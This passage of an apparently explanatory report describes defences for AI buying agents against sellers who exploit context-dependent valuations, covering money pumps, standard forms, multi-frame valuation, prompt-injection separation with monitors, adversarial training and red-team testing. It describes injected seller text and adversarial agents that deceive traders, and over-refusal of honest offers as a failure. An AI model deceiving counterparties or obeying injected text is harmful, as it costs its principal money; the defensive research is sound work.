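If the agent learns that the colours drawn from the two urns match, it no longer cares which urn its ticket is for, because the two red tickets will pay the same and so will the two black ones. If it learns that the colours differ, the known-red ticket will pay the same as the unknown-black one, and the known-black ticket the same as the unknown-red one. The agent may then find the unknown-red ticket at least as good as the known-red one. If it instead prefers known-red to unknown-red, it must also prefer unknown-black to known-black, because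 these pay the same as known-red and unknown-red respectively. So for at least one colour, the agent prefers the known ticket now but will find the unknown one at least as good whether the colours match or differ.

Suppose the colour is red, and the agent holds a known-red ticket with a $1 charge attached. The trader offers to end the trading for another $1. If the agent refuses, it will hear whether the balls match and may then swap its ticket for an unknown-red one with no charge. The agent foresees that it would swap to escape the charge. It now values the unknown-red ticket at $40 and its own ticket, after both payments, at $48. It therefore pays the extra dollar, although it could have refused the offer and then kept its ticket at no further cost.

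Elga and Gustafsson assume that the agent's preferences are complete, and that it would pay some small amount for anything it prefers. They set aside some agents for whom ambiguity matters only as a tie-breaker. An agent with a margin of *m* does not trade for small gains, so the trader has to make the stakes larger. After the news, the unknown ticket may be better only because it carries no charge, so the agent will swap only if the charge is at least *m*. Before the news, it will pay a fee *f* only if that leaves it at least *m* better off than ending up with the unknown ticket:

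50 − *m* − *f* − 40 ≥ *m*, so *f* ≤ 10 − 2*m*.

The trader can still take $4 from an agent with a margin of $3, but nothing from one with a margin of $5. The argument therefore applies to an agent with a margin only if the agent's dislike of unknown odds is worth more than twice the margin.

Elga and Gustafsson also give a version for agents that treat each trade as their last. Such an agent starts with an unknown ticket plus a small bonus, swaps it for a known ticket with a charge, and after the news swaps back to an unknown ticket without the bonus. The largest bonus it can lose this way is again 10 − 2*m*. Designers who base the margin on the valuation gap between contexts should therefore also measure how much the agent would pay to avoid unknown odds, and use the larger amount.

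## Reduce the influence of context where the agent trades, and test the result

Rules that stop loops do not narrow the valuation gap, so a seller may still be able to talk the agent into a single bad purchase. To prevent that too, the owner has to make the agent's valuations depend less on context, but only in decisions that move money or goods. Describing a hotel warmly to one user and drily to another does no harm, as long as the agent would pay the same for the room in both conversations.

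This keeps the extra work small. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to complete an order, and five of them decide what it buys or at what price. Four extra model calls for each of those five add 20 calls, or 10%. The decision to stop searching should be one of the five, because careful valuation cannot help with an offer the agent never reads. In one of the mock marketplaces described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on the first of 88 pages.

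### Put every offer into a standard form

Before it values an offer, the agent can copy the facts into fixed fields, such as the total price with fees, the condition, the delivery date and the return terms, and discard the seller's wording. In tests by Buecheler and colleagues, GPT-4o responded very differently when told that 90% of buyers keep a product than when told that 10% return it. Both statements would be recorded as a return rate of 10%, so the agent couldn't treat them differently.

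*Advertising to Agents* tested this on models choosing between two software tools, only one of which could do the job. In one task, an email had to reach 120 people and the weaker tool could send to only three. In some versions, the weaker tool's listing also contained praise. GPT-5.4-nano picked the capable tool 49% of the time when the listings were in prose with praise, 75% when they had fields with the praise beside them, and 88% when they had fields alone. It was right 84% of the time with prose and no praise, so it could usually compare the tools' limits when praise didn't distract it. For the larger GPT-5.4-mini, fields made no clear difference, but removing the praise raised accuracy by 13 percentage points.

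The fields also reduced nano's bias towards one position in the list from 71 points to 20. But when given only the fields, nano still chose wrongly 30% of the time with a 300 MB file and limits of 5 MB and 2 GB, so the program that fills in the fields should probably convert the units too.

A standard form can state a fact both ways, such as the chance of success and the matching chance of failure. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for advice on health, money, careers and legal disputes, and each question gave only one of the two. The advice differed between the two versions in 32.4% of cases. It rarely flipped from yes to no, but it often moved between "uncertain" and a definite answer. For a trading agent, that change could decide whether it spends the money.

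The researchers then tried two remedies on three of the models. Stating both probabilities in every question cut the rate of changed advice from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as the 7.1% of answers that changed when the same question was repeated. Telling the model to look past the framing cut the rate only to 22.8%.

Instructions also had limited effect in other tests. In *Advertising to Agents*, a warning about commercial partners affected only one of the five models. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a shopping agent was told to ignore position and prioritise price, but position still affected its choices enough to matter economically. Changing what the agent reads seems to work better than asking it to disregard part of it.

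But a structured format does not protect the agent if it still contains the sales text. Buecheler and colleagues also tested Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each option instead of text. Giving Jev the product details as a structured object that still included the seller's claim raised the price premium it would accept for a strong popularity claim from 2.0% to 10.8%.

A seller can also put a false number in a field, and *Advertising to Agents* did not test ways of verifying such numbers. A language model that fills in the fields from the seller's page still reads the sales text, so it should copy facts that someone can check, such as battery life in hours, and leave out judgements such as "excellent value".

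Fields do not remove the effect of order either. The agent can avoid it by valuing each offer in a separate request. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) tried this with exam questions, asking a model to score each possible answer without seeing the others. On one exam, two or more answers tied for the top score on 6.2% of questions for Claude Haiku 4.5, 14.9% for GPT-4.1 mini and 22.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. A shopping agent can break ties by price, but it pays for one request per offer.

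### Value the offer in several frames

If the owner can't find a standard form that keeps everything relevant, the agent can value the same offer in several frames and trade only if every valuation supports the trade. With valuations of 100 and 90, it buys at 90 or less and sells at 100 or more, like the agent that counts only preferences that hold in every context. The rule sets a separate margin for each item, so if another item's valuations are 96 and 94, the agent refuses to trade it only at prices between those two.

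One frame that the counterparty cannot alter is enough to rule out a loop. If the agent values an item at *v* in that frame, its lowest valuation across all frames is at most *v* and its highest is at least *v*. The agent never buys above the lowest or sells below the highest, so it cannot buy the item and then sell it back for less, whatever the counterparty does to the other frames. This assumes that *v* stays the same between sessions. If it varies by 1 either way, a counterparty could still take up to 2 per item. More frames further protect against overpaying, because *v* itself may be too high, but they also make the agent refuse more honest offers.

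The frames have to differ, because asking the same question again adds little. When Andrews and Sarkar averaged repeated answers, consistency improved only modestly. Changing the order of the options does more. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that comparing 160 options in several orders, or in stages, raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points over a single pass.

In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) tested a rule of this kind on models that predicted which of two changes would improve a machine-learning program. A model judged each pair in both orders, and its verdict counted only if the two answers agreed. This doubled the number of calls but cut the variation between runs from 5.1 points to 1.7.

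Agreement did not guarantee accuracy. On programs that had not yet been improved, the models gave a verdict on 76% of pairs and were right on 82.8% of those. Once a program had three or more improvements, they gave a verdict on 85% of pairs but were right on only 56.9% of those. A trading agent could likewise judge a product the same way in every frame while knowing little about it.

A rule that lets the agent decline can also look better than it is, because the agent can make fewer wrong choices just by deciding less often. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) compared two ways of varying a question before combining a model's answers. Varying the examples in the prompt instead of paraphrasing it reduced wrong choices from 20.5% of cases to 17.0%, but it also reduced right choices from 50.0% to 43.7%, because the model decided fewer cases. When the model did decide, it was right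 71% of the time with paraphrases and 72% with examples.

The agent could instead average its valuations and trade at 95 in both directions, so that it refuses fewer offers. Dragonevskiy tried something similar with probabilities, changing a small model's answers as little as possible to make them consistent. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% when claims were reconciled with their denials, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% when answers to two versions of the same question were reconciled. Averaging removes the difference between two answers, but if one was good and the other bad, it makes the good one worse.

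When the frames disagree, the agent can ask the principal. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent act if one action is acceptable under every set of preferences the user might have, and ask if each set permits some action but no single action is acceptable under all of them. For a purchase, the frames need to agree only on whether to buy. If the agent values an item at 100 in one frame and 90 in another, it can buy at 85 because both valuations support the purchase. At 95 they conflict, so the agent should ask if the item is expensive enough to justify interrupting the principal.

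### Keep counterparties' text apart from instructions

A seller's text can change both the agent's goal and how much it values an offer. One defence is to settle the plan before the agent reads that text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a design in which a trusted planner uses only the user's request to list the actions the task needs, and a monitor checks every later action against the list. If the plan is to buy one pair of headphones for at most $120, a product page cannot add a step in which the agent sells something, so a counterparty cannot complete a loop of trades. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, recommends keeping control of the funds outside the program that does the reasoning.

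Web shopping makes the separation harder because the agent has to look at pages that mix the shop's own content with other people's. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, replaced reviews, comments and advertisements with labelled placeholders. If the agent needs information from a hidden passage, it asks a second model, whose answers cannot contain an instruction because they may only be a yes or no, a number, a date or an item from a fixed list.

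The researchers tested three models on 100 tasks across ten mock websites. The agents completed about as many tasks as before, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. In a separate test, none of the injected instructions succeeded.

However, this design treats a shop's official product descriptions as trusted, so it leaves most of a seller's framing in place. The owner could hide those descriptions too and let the agent ask the second model about them. The questions would need care, because if the agent asks for a rating of a product from 1 to 10, the seller's praise can still influence the second model's answer, even though a number cannot contain an instruction.

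Strict separation can also stop an agent from doing its job. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences and found that 33 needed extra computation and that most could not support tasks that require the agent to act on outside text. In *ATrust*, Zhang and Lu (2026) report that one strict design completed none of the 60 tasks in a benchmark that included shopping.

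Their own system starts by trusting only the user's request, then admits each piece of outside text that the task requires. With GPT-4o, it reduced the attack success rate from 37.8% to 4.4%, and the agent completed more tasks than it had without a defence. But a filter like this admits text based on relevance, so it would probably let through a flattering description of the right headphones. Separation therefore mainly defends against theft and unwanted actions, and the agent still needs a standard form or several frames to protect its valuations.

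### Train the model against a trader

An owner who can retrain the model may be able to narrow the gap that way. In Dragonevskiy's scheme, the model gives probabilities for related claims while a trader looks for bets that guarantee a profit. Training then penalises the model in proportion to that profit. If the model gives a claim a probability of 0.6 in one format and 0.4 in another, the trader makes 0.1 per unit staked, and the penalty pushes the two answers closer together.

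The penalty alone does not determine where they meet. Two answers of 0.5 remove the profit, and so do two answers of 0.9 or of 0.1. The full version therefore adds a calibration term, the squared difference between each probability *p* and the truth *t* (1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false), for claims whose truth is known. The model learns to minimise

task error + *λ* × profit + *μ*(*p* − *t*)²,

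where *λ* and *μ* set the weights of the two extra terms. If the claim is true, two answers of 0.5 now have a squared error of 0.25 each, against 0.01 each for two answers of 0.9.

The table compares each trained model with a control that trained on the same task without either extra term. Profits are per unit staked.

| Experiment | Model and number of penalised runs | Profit from a claim and its denial | Profit between two formats | Correct answers on new facts |
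|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-A1, penalty only | Qwen2.5 1.5B, 4 | 0.331 → 0.003 | 0.094 → 0.043 | 86.2% → 78.9% |
| E-A1b, with calibration | Qwen2.5 1.5B, 10 | 0.282 → 0.0015 | 0.116 → 0.041 | 83.2% → 84.8% |
| E-A2, larger model | Qwen2.5 7B, 4 | 0.118 → 0.000 | 0.059 → 0.030 | One run fell to 51.3% |
| E-A3, another model family | Phi-3.5 mini, 6 | 0.086 → 0.000 | 0.125 → 0.061 | 77.6% → 82.2% |

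In E-A1, half of the penalised runs collapsed into uninformative answers. Some runs answered 0.5 to everything, and others gave extreme answers that were consistent with each other but unrelated to the truth. With the calibration term, eight of ten runs met the stability standard Dragonevskiy had set in advance, and one of the other two narrowly missed it.

The method transferred only partly to the 7-billion-parameter model. The profit between formats fell by a factor of 1.9, just short of the target of 2, and one of the four runs collapsed. Four later runs, with a smaller *λ* or a larger *μ*, all avoided collapse. Four runs are too few to establish a reliable setting, but they suggest that owners will have to tune the weights for each model. E-A2 also replaced the calculated best bets with a trader that had to learn which bets were worth making. The small model trained this way did about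 as well as before on both kinds of bet.

In E-A3, Dragonevskiy removed the penalty and kept the calibration term to find out which of them narrowed the difference between contexts. The profit between formats was then 0.137, no better than the control's 0.116, so the narrowing came from the penalty. For bets on a claim and its denial, calibration accounted for part of the improvement, lowering the profit from 0.282 to 0.118 without the trader.

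E-A3 also tested the Phi model on a claim denied in wording that had not appeared in training. Most of the improvement carried over. The profit was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 for the control and almost exactly zero for the trained model on the familiar wording.

E-A3 also confirmed that the larger Qwen model's apparent consistency before this training was partly overconfidence. On every kind of question, at least nine in ten of its answers were above about 0.95 or below about 0.05. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the profit from such bets as a training reward, and they point out that a forecaster who is certain of one absurd outcome is perfectly consistent.

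All of these experiments trained a model's probabilities rather than what it would pay for goods. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to choose portfolios according to a specified attitude to risk, and its choices closely matched the target. An owner could combine the two methods by giving the model a target valuation for each item and penalising it when its valuations differ between wordings. Until someone tests this on purchases, owners have more reason to start with the standard form, which needs no retraining.

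### Test the defended agent

A tester who knows how the defence works should then try to take money from the agent. Real counterparties may learn how it works too, and Nikolić and colleagues note that attacks adapted to a defence reliably get past methods that only filter or warn. The tester must also use contexts that the designers did not use to build the defence. The tester can be a language model. In *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated marketplace, an adversarial agent has instructions to extract money from the other traders, with tactics such as listing goods it doesn't own and exaggerating the condition of goods.

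The test should allow everything that the agent can do in use, including resale, returns and new sessions. It should also mix in honest offers that look like the tester's. The report then needs at least these figures:

- The net loss per unit traded. If the agent buys ten items at 96, sells them back at 94 and ends with the goods it started with, it has lost 20 on 20 units, or 1 per unit. Any goods left over count at an independent market price, so that overpayments also appear in the total.
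- The losses summed over all sessions and copies. A loss of 20 may look harmless in one session, but 400 such sessions lose 8,000.
- The share of honest trades refused, and the gain the principal lost as a result. If the agent refuses 40 of 400 honest offers, the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%. The same offers put to the undefended agent show how many refusals the defence caused.

The tester should also report the result of each strategy separately. Suppose 99 strategies fail and earn the agent 5,000 between them, while one works and costs it 4,000. The agent is 1,000 ahead overall, but a real counterparty would drop the 99 and repeat the one that worked.

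### How much 300 failed attempts prove

If a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none produces a profitable loop, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. At a success rate of 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. When every attempt fails, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3 divided by the number of attempts, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures. If one of the 300 attempts succeeds, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

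Even a rate of 1% may be too high. Over 10,000 sessions, it would allow 100 loops. If the principal lost 100 on each loop, the total loss would be 10,000.

The calculation also requires independent attempts. Buecheler and colleagues ran 1,152 trials for each sales claim, but used only six pairs of products. For one claim, the premium ranged from 10% for one pair to over 26% for another. If 300 attempts covered six products, 50 times each, and success depended entirely on the product, they would amount to only six attempts. If all six failed, we could conclude only that the success rate is below about 39%.

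Attempts are also not independent if the tester learns from each failure. It is better to let the tester experiment first, then settle on one strategy and run it 300 times on newly chosen products in new sessions. The resulting limit applies only to that tester and strategy. A more skilled tester might succeed every time. Any change to the model, its instructions or its permissions calls for a new test.

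### Signs that the defence has failed

An agent that refuses every trade loses nothing to the tester, so a low loss means little without the figure for honest trades. An agent that refuses only difficult cases is harder to spot, but the designers can check whether its refusals cluster around particular products or sellers.

Another bad sign is a valuation gap that is much larger for unfamiliar wordings than for familiar ones. If the gap is 1 in the contexts used to build the defence and 8 in new ones, the agent has probably learned to recognise the familiar phrases. Adding the new phrases to the training set would lower the measured gap without showing that it would be smaller for other unfamiliar wordings, so the designers need new wordings for every round of testing.

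The defence may also have removed context that matters to the principal, so the test should include changes that ought to alter the agent's valuation. The agent should pay more for an umbrella when its principal is about to walk home in the rain, and less for a bicycle with a cracked frame. It should be willing to sell below the purchase price after a real fall in the market. If a cracked frame makes no difference to what the agent will pay, the standard form may have no field for condition, and the agent will appear consistent while overpaying for damaged goods.
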